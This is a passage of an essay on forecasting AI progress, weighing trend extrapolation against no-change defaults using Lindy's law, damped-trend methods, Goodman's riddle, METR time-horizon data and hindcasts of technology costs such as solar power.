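Ord shows that the formula doesn't depend on the idea of a random moment. Suppose that a trend has the same chance of ending in every year, but that nobody knows what the chance is. Each year that the trend survives is evidence against the high values. If the yearly rate k could equally well be anything from 0 up to some maximum K, the overall chance of lasting T years is the average of e^(−kT) over those values:

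S(T) = (1 − e^(−KT))/(KT)

Once T is large compared with 1/K, this is almost exactly 1/(KT), the scale-free belief that Gott's formula requires. Gott's formula is a continuous version of the sunrise problem. Laplace's rule, applied to seven yearly successes, gives an 80 percent chance of two more, so the chance of an end within two years is 20 percent, compared with 22 percent under Gott's formula.

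On this account, an old trend need not have grown any sturdier. The observer has simply learned that it was one of the sturdier ones. Ord shows that the effect can survive even if the trend becomes more fragile each year, although the numbers change. If the risk of ending rises in proportion to the trend's age, his method gives

P(at least Y more years) = (t/(t + Y))²

Under the squared formula, a seven-year-old trend has a 60 percent chance of lasting two more years, and its median remaining life is about 2.9 years. Mandelbrot's version of Lindy's law, in which the average remaining life equals the age, leads to the same formula. Alexander's version makes the median remaining life equal the age, and Ord notes that the two versions cannot both hold. If the risk of a trend ending rises exponentially, as the risk of death does in old age, the Lindy effect disappears. Spending on AI has grown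 very fast, so a rising risk is easy to imagine.

The formula also assumes that the trend might last almost indefinitely, which cannot be right for AI. It gives a 6.5 percent chance of another hundred years, which would be 171 doublings at METR's original seven-month doubling time. Someone who rules out very long durations has to move their probability to shorter ones. Ruling out anything beyond 30 more years raises the chance that the trend ends within two years from 22 to 27 percent, and ruling out anything beyond ten raises it to 38 percent. So the observation that all exponentials end gives some reason to expect the trend to end sooner, but only if the person making it can argue that the limit is fairly near.

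### Is now a typical moment to be asking?

Gott would not use his formula at a wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin. The formula would give a one-day-old marriage an even chance of ending by the following day.

People who ask about AI may have the opposite problem. Few people wondered in 2019 how long language models would keep improving, but many do now because the progress has become conspicuous. If interest in a trend grows steadily from zero until the trend ends, the average person who asks is two-thirds of the way through it. The chance of at least Y more years then again follows the squared formula, which implies a 40 percent chance that the AI trend breaks within two years. The same problem applies to any boom that draws attention as it grows.

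The choice of starting date also distorts the estimate, because people usually pick it after seeing where the line looks straight. Alexander himself calls the usual date of 2019 somewhat arbitrary. Still, under every version of the rule considered here, a seven-year-old trend has at least a 60 percent chance of lasting two more years. Someone who knows only the trend's age therefore has no good reason to treat a stall in that period as likely, or to plan as if one were impossible.

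### The damped trend

These probabilities concern how long a trend lasts, whereas a planner usually wants to know how far it will go. Forecasters in business and economics have a standard compromise between projecting no change and projecting the full trend. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, started from a method that keeps running estimates of a quantity's current level and its current slope, giving more weight to recent observations. They added a damping factor, φ (phi), which shrinks the slope at every step into the future:

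forecast after h steps = level + slope × (φ + φ² + ... + φ^h)

The forecast is no change if φ is 0, and the trend continues in full if φ is 1. For values in between, each step adds less than the one before, and the total change approaches slope × φ/(1 − φ).

For a quantity that grows exponentially, the level and slope can refer to its logarithm, so that the slope is a number of doublings per year. If a quantity has been doubling twice a year and φ is 0.8, the damped trend forecasts 1.6 doublings in the first year, 1.28 in the second and 1.02 in the third, or 3.9 in all. The full trend gives 6 doublings and the no-change forecast gives 0. Over the three years, the quantity grows about 15-fold under the damped trend and 64-fold under the full one.

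The effect of φ depends on the length of the time step. At 0.8 per year, the damped trend allows four more years' worth of growth in total. Mistakenly applying 0.8 to each month would allow only four more months' worth.

The damped trend can also represent the risk that growth will stop. Suppose that growth continues at full speed until the trend ends and then stops completely, and that the trend has a 20 percent chance of ending each year. The chances that it is still running in the first, second and third years are 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512, so the average growth over all possible futures equals the damped forecast. The most likely outcome, however, is the full 6 doublings, with a 51 percent chance. Two people who agree about the risk should therefore give different forecasts if one wants the most likely outcome and the other wants the average.

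Lindy's law can replace the constant 20 percent. It gives a seven-year-old trend a 7/8 chance of lasting one more year, a 7/9 chance of lasting two and a 7/10 chance of lasting three, which gives an average of 4.7 doublings. The table compares the forecasts over longer periods.

| Forecast, in doublings | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Damped trend, φ = 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
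| Average under Lindy's law, seven-year-old trend | 1.8 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 11.9 |
| Full trend | 2 | 6 | 10 | 20 |

The damped trend can never exceed 8 doublings here, but the average under Lindy's law has no ceiling, because a trend becomes more likely to continue the longer it lasts.

### What the forecasting competitions found

The evidence for damping comes mainly from competitions that the statistician Spyros Makridakis organized. The first, published in 1982, used 1,001 real data series, including company sales, economic statistics and population figures. The organizers hid the last part of each series, ran 21 automatic forecasting methods on the rest, and compared the forecasts with the hidden values. Methods that projected a straight line typically overshot at longer range.

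Gardner and McKenzie repeated the exercise with their own forecasting method, which can damp trends. Its average error was 16.2 percent, compared with 18.1 percent for the same method without damping. The two were about equally accurate one or two steps ahead, but at 18 steps the errors were 21.7 and 24.8 percent. Damping helped with monthly and quarterly series, whose trends were erratic. It did not help with the yearly series in a smaller sample, most of which had strong trends. A rival method that damped every series produced forecasts well below the data whenever a strong trend persisted.

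A later competition, M3, used 3,003 series. Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, calls it the only study in which another method beat his damped trend. The winner, the Theta method, amounts to projecting half the slope of a straight line fitted to the data, so it too lies between the two defaults. When Gardner and McKenzie let a computer choose φ for each M3 series, it damped the trend in 84 percent and left it at full strength in only about 12 percent.

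Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a Golden Rule?*, reanalyzed 998 of the monthly M3 series. The damped trend method again did best overall, and a common undamped trend method did poorly. But on series where the same methods consistently performed well, a more flexible statistical model was about 35 percent more accurate than some of the simplest methods. They concluded that forecasters can avoid the loss of accuracy from automatic caution by examining the particular series first.

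These results support damping as a general practice, but they give little guidance on how much to damp a forecast of AI progress. The competitions tested straight-line trends in ordinary units, and the yearly forecasts reached only six years ahead. Gardner and McKenzie thought exponential trends "probably a dangerous option" in an automatic system. METR's chart, with its points close to a line for years, looks most like the yearly series for which damping made little difference, and Gardner warns that his method may forecast too little growth in such cases. Fitting φ to a steady trend would give a value near 1 even if the trend was about to break, because the past data would look identical. The 0.8 in the example is therefore an illustration, not an estimate.

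### What counts as a conservative forecast?

Armstrong, Green and Graefe make the most general case for caution in *Golden rule of forecasting* (2015). They derived 28 guidelines from the rule "be conservative" and found 105 papers that compared forecasts made with and without them. Of these papers, 102 supported the guidelines. Their reply to critics, *Golden Rule of forecasting rearticulated* (2015), estimates that breaking a single guideline increases error by 44 percent.

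The evidence for damping trends is thinner. In eight papers, damping reduced error by an average of 12 percent when a series was unstable. Armstrong and colleagues also advise damping when the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back, which would cover a forecast for 2035 based on data that begin in 2019. The 43 percent reduction in error reported for this case comes from one paper. Gardner generally favors damping but finds this guideline too cautious. He forecasts how many frequent-flyer miles airline customers will redeem, and mergers and rule changes often leave him with little relevant history but strong reasons to expect growth.

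Armstrong and colleagues first defined conservatism as predicting less change when uncertain, but they abandoned that definition. Their counterexample is a poor country that has just removed many barriers to trade and investment. Cutting its growth forecast would ignore what economists know about such reforms, so it would not be conservative. They settled on a broader definition, under which a conservative forecast fits everything known about the situation and about forecasting methods. Under that definition, lowering a projection of AI progress merely because the result looks large is not conservative. A forecaster who lowers it needs some evidence that the growth is unstable or that something is about to slow it.

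## Which trend counts as the status quo?

A forecaster who has decided how far to trust trends still has to decide which trend to extend. Every default holds something constant, which can be a level, a growth rate, or the rate at which growth speeds up.

Suppose a town had 100 electric cars in 2023, 110 in 2024 and 132 in 2025. Someone who expects the number to stay the same forecasts 132 for 2026. Someone who expects another year of 20 percent growth forecasts 158. But the growth rate doubled from 10 to 20 percent, and someone who expects it to double again forecasts 185. All three can fairly claim to assume that things will go on as before.

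### Goodman's riddle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the general problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) and called it the new riddle of induction. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so people expect the next one to be green. Goodman invented the word "grue" to show what this reasoning leaves out. A thing is grue if someone examines it before a chosen future date, such as the start of 2030, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for an emerald first dug up in 2031.

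Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" as a trick word just because its definition mentions a date, since which definitions need a date depends on which words a person starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise, so for them "green" is the word whose definition mentions a date. They would see a green emerald in 2031 as a break in the pattern.

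The measurements of AI so far fit "the time horizon doubles every seven months" and "the time horizon doubles every seven months until 2030 and then stays constant" equally well. What counts as no change also depends on which quantity we track. The size of an economy changes every year, while its growth rate may appear constant for decades.

Goodman proposed preferring the words that people have most often projected successfully in the past, a quality he called entrenchment. "Green" has a long history of such use, unlike "grue". By this test, economic growth has a far better claim to be the status quo trend than the time horizon, which METR introduced in 2025. But entrenchment can mislead. In 1750, living standards had shown no lasting growth for thousands of years, so the entrenched expectation was that they would stay level, and the industrial revolution soon proved it wrong.

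### The candidates side by side

Income per head in the richest countries has grown by close to 2 percent a year for more than a century, through two world wars and the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. AI has not visibly changed this rate. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1 percent in a year, at the low end of the range for the past two years.

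Different measures of AI progress follow different trends, and even a single measure can show more than one. The online post *METR Time Horizons* reports that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since, and it predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has instead risen roughly linearly, by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

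| Quantity | What a forecaster could hold constant | If it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Income per head in rich countries | Growth of about 2% a year | 10% higher in five years |
| US output per hour | Growth of 2.1% a year | 11% higher in five years |
| Time horizon, older pace | Doubling time of seven months | About 380 times longer in five years |
| Time horizon, recent pace | Tenfold growth a year | 100,000 times longer in five years |
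| Best ECI score | 14 points a year | 70 points higher in five years |
| World economy over thousands of years | The rate at which growth speeds up | Growth above 30% a year, beginning between 2043 and 2065 |

The longest time horizon that Kinniment and colleagues measured among public models in November 2026 was 27 hours. By late 2031, it would grow to about five years of full-time work at the older pace and more than a thousand years at the recent pace. The ECI forecast falls between the two. If 5 points still correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, 70 points are 14 doublings, or a factor of about 16,000.

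Forecasts of different quantities can all come true for a while. The length of tasks AI systems can complete has already risen from seconds to more than a day while productivity kept growing at about 2 percent a year. But these forecasts can all hold until 2031 only if systems that complete five-year projects add no more to output each year than earlier inventions did.

Gott's formula, a version of Lindy's law, estimates a trend's chance of continuing from its age alone. Economic growth of a few percent a year has lasted about 200 years, so the formula gives it a 98 percent chance of lasting five more. The AI trend is seven years old, so its chance is 58 percent. If both figures are right, the chance that both trends continue is at least 56 percent (98 + 58 − 100). Anyone who thinks that five-year AI projects and 2 percent growth cannot coexist must therefore reject at least one of the figures.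 The formula favors the older trend, but it leaves out the possibility that one trend will end the other.

### A starting point from the history of effort

Another approach is to ignore growth and consider how long people have been trying to build transformative AI. The 8 percent chance by 2036 that Karnofsky quotes comes from a report on "semi-informative priors" by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Davidson imagines a person who goes into isolation when AI research begins and learns each year only how long people have been trying, how much they have invested, and whether they have succeeded.

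A simple version of the calculation treats each year as one trial. After 65 years of failure, from 1956 to 2021, Laplace's rule gives a 19 percent chance of success within the next 15 years. But the rule also implies an even chance of success in the first year, which nobody should believe about 1956. Starting from a 1 in 300 chance for the first year, and updating in the same way, gives a 4 percent chance over the same 15 years.

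The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. Davidson considered researchers' time and computing power as alternatives to calendar years, and both have grown quickly. If the next 15 years contain as much effort as the previous 65, the same starting probability of 1 in 300 gives a 15 percent chance of success in that time. Counting effort also makes the starting date less important, because even someone who thinks humanity has been implicitly working on AI for 10,000 years should expect the coming decades to hold a large share of all the research and computation.

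Davidson's best guess is a 20 percent chance of transformative AI by 2100, based only on the history of efforts to build it and the fact that nobody has succeeded yet. His ranges are wide, from 1 to 18 percent for 2036 and from 5 to 35 percent for 2100, because that history leaves a lot to judgment. The calculation deliberately leaves out everything that AI systems have learned to do, and it still does not put the chance near zero. Karnofsky's estimate for 2100 is about two-thirds, and he argues that evidence about AI itself can make up the difference.

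### Will 2 percent growth absorb AI?

The case for the economic default is that growth has stayed steady through several inventions that people expected to transform everything. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, applies the same thinking to AI research. He observes that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but release software only moderately faster, and that it is unclear whether users are better off. He thinks this should be the default expectation for other work too. In his view, people can hand AI any task they understand well enough to specify, but the work between those tasks is hard to formalize, and humans will remain the bottleneck there. He also points out that individual scientists have become more productive while collective scientific progress has slowed by most measures.

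Karnofsky replies that 2 percent growth cannot last either, and puts the limit at about 80 more centuries. Growing at 2 percent a year for 8,000 years would multiply the economy by nearly 10^69, roughly the number of atoms in the galaxy. Like the claim that all exponential growth eventually slows, this argument gives no date for the change, so it is no reason to expect one by 2050.

His better argument is that steady growth is a recent pattern. The world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all of earlier history, and its growth has mostly accelerated over thousands of years. The economist David Roodman extended this acceleration in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, the source of the dates 2043 to 2065 in the table. "Explosive" growth there means more than 30 percent a year. At 30 percent, the economy would double every 2.6 years instead of every 35.

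Such dates come from a curve on which each doubling takes, for example, half as long as the one before. If an economy doubles in 16 years, then in eight, then in four, and so on, the total time never exceeds 32 years, however many doublings there are. No real economy can double endlessly in 32 years, so growth must fall below this curve at some point, but it matters whether growth passes 30 percent first.

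The last 200 years count against Roodman's curve, because growth held steady when the curve implied it would keep speeding up. Karnofsky suggests this pause in acceleration may be a "blip". He says a larger economy once led to faster growth through a feedback loop, and new technology could restore that loop. He admits there are good reasons not to put much weight on the projection. Davidson examined the arguments on both sides in another report and concluded that both explosive growth and stagnation were plausible.

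### Evidence that growth is speeding up

AI may have its own feedback loop. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides it into steps: more capable AI supplies more research labor, which increases total research effort, which produces more capable AI. Someone who holds the acceleration constant assumes that this loop is strong enough to keep shortening the time between gains.

METR looked for signs of the loop at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR thought that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The Rundown AI's news report *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) cautions that METR did not run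 a controlled experiment, that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative, and that the measured gains were on clearly defined tasks.

Davidson took the result as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. He argues that a doubling of speed without a shortage of computing power rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, but that a shortage could still appear later. One doubling at one company, measured over about a year, is a short record for projecting an acceleration. But it shows that a constant growth rate for AI is an assumption, which could be too low or too high.

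### Capability has no natural unit

Unlike dollars or hours of work, capability has no unit with a meaning outside the forecast. Critics of AI trend lines therefore object that any statement about how fast it grows depends on the scale. For example, each step up in earthquake magnitude corresponds to about 32 times as much energy, so earthquakes of magnitude 5, 6 and 7 increase steadily in magnitude but exponentially in energy. Seismologists can use both scales because energy is a physical quantity. Test scores rank AI models, but nothing physical fixes the size of the gaps between them.

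If we treat the time horizon literally as an amount of capability, each doubling adds as much capability as the entire previous history of AI. This leads to the odd conclusion that a new version of an existing model could be a larger advance than all the work from the first computers to the version before it. The same measurements also support describing AI as advancing at a constant pace, because each doubling is an equal step on a logarithmic scale.

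The ECI does not measure progress in hours, but it assumes a sigmoid, under which an improvement from 27 to 50 percent on a given benchmark counts the same as one from 50 to 73. Another curve could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. The choice of tests matters too, because benchmark designers try to distinguish between current models and may add more tests of whatever those models have recently learned. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, but noted that these were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, where a program can check the answers, and progress in other skills may not have sped up as much.

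Nguyen and Fithian examined the problem most closely, using results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, f, that could rise steeply in some places and slowly in others:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × difficulty, where difficulty = f(log t) + variation between tasks

Here α is the AI system's ability, and β sets how strongly difficulty lowers its chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t. Because f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, multiplying the time horizon by the same factor does not always reflect the same gain in ability. This method also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did. The improvement in prediction came mostly from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the revised horizons fell outside METR's original 95 percent confidence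 intervals.

They did not dispute the exponential growth. When they set human time aside and plotted each system's ability, α, on a suitably stretched scale, the chart was almost identical to METR's. The steady climb therefore does not depend on the flawed assumption about task length, but it may be a climb in ability at the tasks rather than in a length of time. They also warn that difficulty may not keep rising in the same way on tasks longer than those in the current set. In other fields, human time may predict little. When METR tried its method on video understanding, the time a task took people correlated only weakly with whether AI succeeded.

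The lack of a unit of capability undermines claims that one model is ten times as capable as another, or that capability as such is accelerating. It matters less for forecasts of particular events. "By 2029 an AI system will complete half of a given set of month-long software tasks" needs no such unit, and anyone with the tasks can check it. Problems arise when someone generalizes from those tasks to all work.

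### Benchmarks against work inside AI companies

Some analysts estimate the time horizons of new models from their ECI scores. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these estimates with horizons he inferred from real work inside two companies, using OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and what Google published about Gemini 4 Argon. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on September 1, 2026, the benchmark-based estimate was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

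Naam attributes the gap to the tidiness of benchmark tasks. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. But it also wrote that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its measures of agents' activity, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

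Naam lists three replies from critics, and two of them concern the measure and Anthropic's position. The first is that the ECI might not be the ideal measure. But it would have to be badly wrong to explain the gap. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 25 points at the original rate of conversion, which is more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The second is that Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals. Outsiders cannot check this because, as Naam complains, Anthropic has not published comparable data. But the 33-fold gap is between estimates and internal results for matched models at a different company, so a lead at Anthropic would not explain it.

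The remaining reply, that some of the tasks may be impossible, is stronger. Researchers sometimes delegate tasks that no agent could complete, because the premise is mistaken or necessary files are missing. Suppose that on feasible tasks an agent's 80 percent horizon is one-fifth as long as its 50 percent horizon, as is typical on METR's tests. If 15 percent of all tasks are impossible, the agent must succeed on 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall, which makes its 80 percent horizon five times shorter than it is on feasible tasks. If 19 percent are impossible, it becomes 32 times shorter, which is nearly the whole gap. At 20 percent, no 80 percent horizon exists, however good the agent is. In all three cases the 50 percent horizon shrinks by less than half.

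But Naam also reports that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. A fixed share of impossible tasks would not explain this slowdown, because the shortened horizon would still double as quickly as before. If the gap were constant, a trend forecaster could delay each milestone by about three years, the time that five doublings take at seven months each. A widening gap is more serious because it suggests that the benchmark trend is the wrong one to extend.

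OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check. According to The Rundown AI, in March 2026 agents completed 23 percent of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, and in October they completed 46 percent. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Fitting METR's curve through the middle of each range puts the 50 percent horizon at about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October, a doubling time of about five months. That is at least as fast as METR's original trend. In the same fit, the 80 percent horizon rose only from about 13 to 17 minutes.

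These figures are uncertain. OpenAI's mix of tasks changed over the period, perhaps because researchers became better at choosing what to delegate, and the 80 percent horizons are far shorter than any task in the data. Still, the figures suggest that two forecasters could disagree about the pace of progress inside a single company while both read the numbers correctly. A laboratory that checks every result can benefit from agents that succeed half the time, so for its purposes growth has been fast. A business that wants to leave agents unsupervised needs the higher success rate, and has seen much less improvement.

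## How accurate have the two defaults been for past technologies?

The Makridakis competitions tested forecasting methods on old data, mostly from business, economics and population statistics. Other researchers have since run the same kind of test, known as hindcasting, on technologies. They usually forecast the cost of making one unit, such as a transistor or a watt of solar capacity.

### Sixty-two technologies

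In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected yearly cost and production data for 62 technologies, covering 10 to 39 years each. They tested six previously proposed formulas. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for airplanes in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles.

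Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The two performed similarly because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. If total output doubles every three years, "20 percent cheaper per doubling" and "20 percent cheaper every three years" are the same forecast. The laws' forecasts differ only when production growth speeds up or slows down, and the database had too few such cases to distinguish them. We therefore can't tell from these results whether a trend would continue if the effort behind it fell.

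A formula that combined the two laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it. Accuracy differed about ten times as much between technologies as between the other five formulas, so the choice among those five mattered little.

Even a good method produces forecasts with a wide range of error. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues projected that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they projected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11.

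### How wide should a trend forecast be?

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly such ranges should widen. They describe the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. In a random walk, each shock shifts all later values, which would not happen if costs only scattered around a fixed line.

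To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster takes the latest value and adds τ times the average yearly change over the past m years. This can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate over the coming τ years, which contributes a variance of K²τ. The forecaster also has only a noisy estimate of the drift, with a variance of K²/m, and projecting it τ years ahead multiplies that variance by τ². Adding the two gives

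variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

With seven years of data, about the length of METR's record of time horizons, the bracket equals 2.57 for a two-year forecast and 14 for a seven-year one. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it is about 2.3 times as large at seven years as at two. These are errors in a logarithm, so a forecaster who typically misses by a factor of 2 at two years should expect to miss by a factor of about 5 at seven. Half of the variance at seven years comes from not knowing the true rate.

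Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, each using only six years of data to predict up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula implies, but the average squared error was about twice what it predicts. The main reason seems to be that years of unusually fast or slow progress tend to come in runs. A version of the formula that allows for this matched the errors well, and it gives a ratio of seven-year to two-year errors nearer 2.6.

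The hindcasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than the trend implied, which is a mild argument for damping long-range forecasts. The errors also shrank as Farmer and Lafond used longer records, up to the 16 years they tested. That is a reason to give METR's older data some weight rather than relying only on its faster recent pace.

The formula doesn't account for the risk of choosing the wrong kind of curve. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) examines the cost of electrolyzers, machines that split water with electricity. Models with the same learning rate gave materially different cost projections, depending on whether a producer learns from all of the world's output or only part of it.

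### When does the trend beat no change?

Farmer and Lafond's model also implies how well a no-change forecast would do. Such a forecast avoids the error in estimating the drift but misses the drift itself, so its average squared error is K²τ + μ²τ². Comparing the two expressions, the trend forecast is more accurate on average when

m > (K/μ)²

The forecast horizon cancels out, so the same test applies to forecasts for next year and for 2040. Solar module prices fell by about 10 percent a year with a K of 0.15, so three years of data are enough to make the trend forecast the better bet. Crude oil prices drifted by about 1 percent a year with a K of 0.07, so the trend forecast would need roughly half a century of data.

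The table gives typical errors for a forecaster with seven years of data on each of two technologies. One improves as solar did, and the other has equally noisy costs but no underlying trend. An error of 2.00 means the forecast is typically too high or too low by a factor of two.

| Years ahead | Improving: no-change forecast | Improving: trend forecast | Flat: no-change forecast | Flat: trend forecast |
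|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 1.27 | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| 7 | 2.24 | 1.75 | 1.49 | 1.75 |
| 15 | 5.00 | 2.80 | 1.79 | 2.80 |

The choice of default hardly matters over two years, but it matters a great deal over 15, and which default is more accurate depends on the product. The no-change forecast has an excellent record for mined commodities. The price of coal has fluctuated about threefold over 150 years with no lasting trend, and Farmer and Lafond report similarly flat prices for more than a hundred minerals. The price of solar modules, by contrast, fell by a factor of about 2,330 over roughly six decades.

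### Experts against trend lines

Asking specialists is an alternative to both defaults. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Jing Meng, Rupert Way, Elena Verdolini and Laura Diaz Anadon compared forecasts from experts and from models with actual costs in 2019. The experts gave ranges, in structured surveys, for the future cost of six technologies: nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyzer. The other forecasts came from four models, some based on time and others on the amount installed.

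The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and their middle forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. The experts were also more confident, giving generally narrower ranges. But both sets of forecasts underestimated progress. Actual costs in 2019 were lower than the middle forecasts for five of the six technologies, probably because government policies and market changes sped up progress across the whole energy sector.

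*Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, from the Italian climate research center CMCC, reports that the researchers urge caution because the six technologies are related, the forecasts looked at most ten years ahead, and the period happened to be a good one for clean energy.

Batteries followed the same pattern. According to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, a collection of expert forecasts predicted that battery packs would cost around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Packs reached that price in 2024. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir gave the news site Quartz one explanation: "Experts risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80 percent fall in ten years, even though solar prices had already fallen that fast. He added that prices might still hit a floor, and solar prices did rise in early 2021 when a key material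 became scarce.

### Solar power and the International Energy Agency

The best-known failure of a no-change forecast is the International Energy Agency's (IEA) projection of how much solar capacity the world would install each year. The IEA, which advises governments, publishes its projections in an annual *World Energy Outlook*. The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra charted the projections from successive editions against the actual figures. According to Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the agency's main scenario kept yearly installations at about their current level. When actual installations jumped, the next edition held them constant at the new, higher level.

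Some editions projected a decline in yearly solar additions. The 2015 *Outlook* projected that they would stay below the 2013 level until at least 2035, according to an Energy Watch Group analysis in pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*. The 2018 edition projected a steady fall to about 90 gigawatts (GW) a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world added 150 GW in 2021. In October 2025, the IEA expected that year's additions to reach nearly 600 GW, more than six times what the 2018 edition projected for 2035.

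The agency presents these projections as scenarios that show where existing and announced policies lead, and governments kept adopting new policies. That could excuse the error in any one edition, but a forecaster who misses in the same direction year after year should adjust for it.

According to pv magazine, a study of every *Outlook* from 1993 to 2022 found that the IEA's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate. Assuming that little will change causes only small errors for total demand, which is huge and changes slowly, but large ones for solar, which started small and grew exponentially.

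The agency has since raised its forecasts. By the end of 2022, its separate medium-term forecast for renewables had grown 76% in two years, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*. The 2024 *Outlook* projected that solar generation would quadruple by 2030 and that solar would become the world's largest source of electricity by 2033, according to Evans and Viisainen's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (2024).

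The IEA is nevertheless forecasting flat solar additions again, at a higher level. The two scenarios in its 2025 edition average 540 and 650 GW of additions a year to 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. The world installed about that much in 2025. A month earlier, the agency had cut its forecast of renewable growth for 2025 to 2030 by 5 percent because it expected less solar, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025).

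The agency's record is a reason to suspect that additions will exceed this line too, but not to expect the old growth rate to last. Additions roughly quadrupled between 2021 and 2025, doubling about every two years. At that pace, installers would add about 19,000 GW of new panels in 2035 alone, while the most ambitious scenario in any *Outlook* up to 2022 had a total of only 15,500 GW installed in 2050. Growth must slow well before 2035, and at some point a projection of level additions will be right.

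People who extended solar's growth also went wrong. Farmer and Lafond noted in an appendix that a simple extrapolation had solar supplying 20 percent of the world's energy by 2027. Solar supplied little more than 3 percent of electricity in 2021, and electricity is only about a fifth of energy use, so that projection will be much too high. They had warned that production strays from an exponential path more than cost does, and they gave no error range for this figure. They contrasted it with an IEA scenario in which solar supplied 16 percent of electricity by 2050, which now looks far too low.

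### Falling birth rates

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander pairs the solar projections with the United Nations' projections of birth rates. In countries where the rate was falling steadily, the UN kept predicting that the fall would soon slow, but the rate kept falling. He thinks South Korea's rate may finally have leveled off in 2025, while Colombia's and Chile's were still falling.

The UN was bound to be right eventually that the decline would flatten, because a birth rate can't fall below zero, but that limit was decades away. A country with 1.2 births per woman that lost 0.05 a year would take 24 years to reach it. Alexander was collecting cases in which forecasters had predicted a flattening too early, so he would have left out trends that flattened on schedule. His examples show that forecasters make this error, but not how often.

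### Which technologies leave a record?

The hindcasting studies have a similar weakness. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten unbroken years of data on both cost and production, which excluded any product that failed after three years. Production rarely fell much for the technologies they did include, so their results describe technologies that people kept making.

Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because they had not improved by a statistically significant amount over the whole record. A forecaster in the middle of that record could not have known which ones to drop. The 13 included crude oil, gasoline, corn and nuclear electricity. Nuclear power became more expensive, and for decades expert forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

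The sample is also lopsided, since chemicals make up 39 of the remaining 53 technologies. Much of the chemical data comes from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book and ends just before the 1973 oil shock, which raised raw material prices for many of these products.

The error formulas can be used to estimate roughly how much the selection matters. If some technologies improve as solar did and the rest stay flat, with equally noisy costs, then with seven years of data the trend forecast has the lower average squared error when more than 32 percent of them are improving. In Farmer and Lafond's original set, 80 percent were improving, so selection would have to be severe for no change to be the better default for the cost of manufactured products. But this calculation covers only products that stay on the market, and it doesn't help predict whether an invention will arrive at all.

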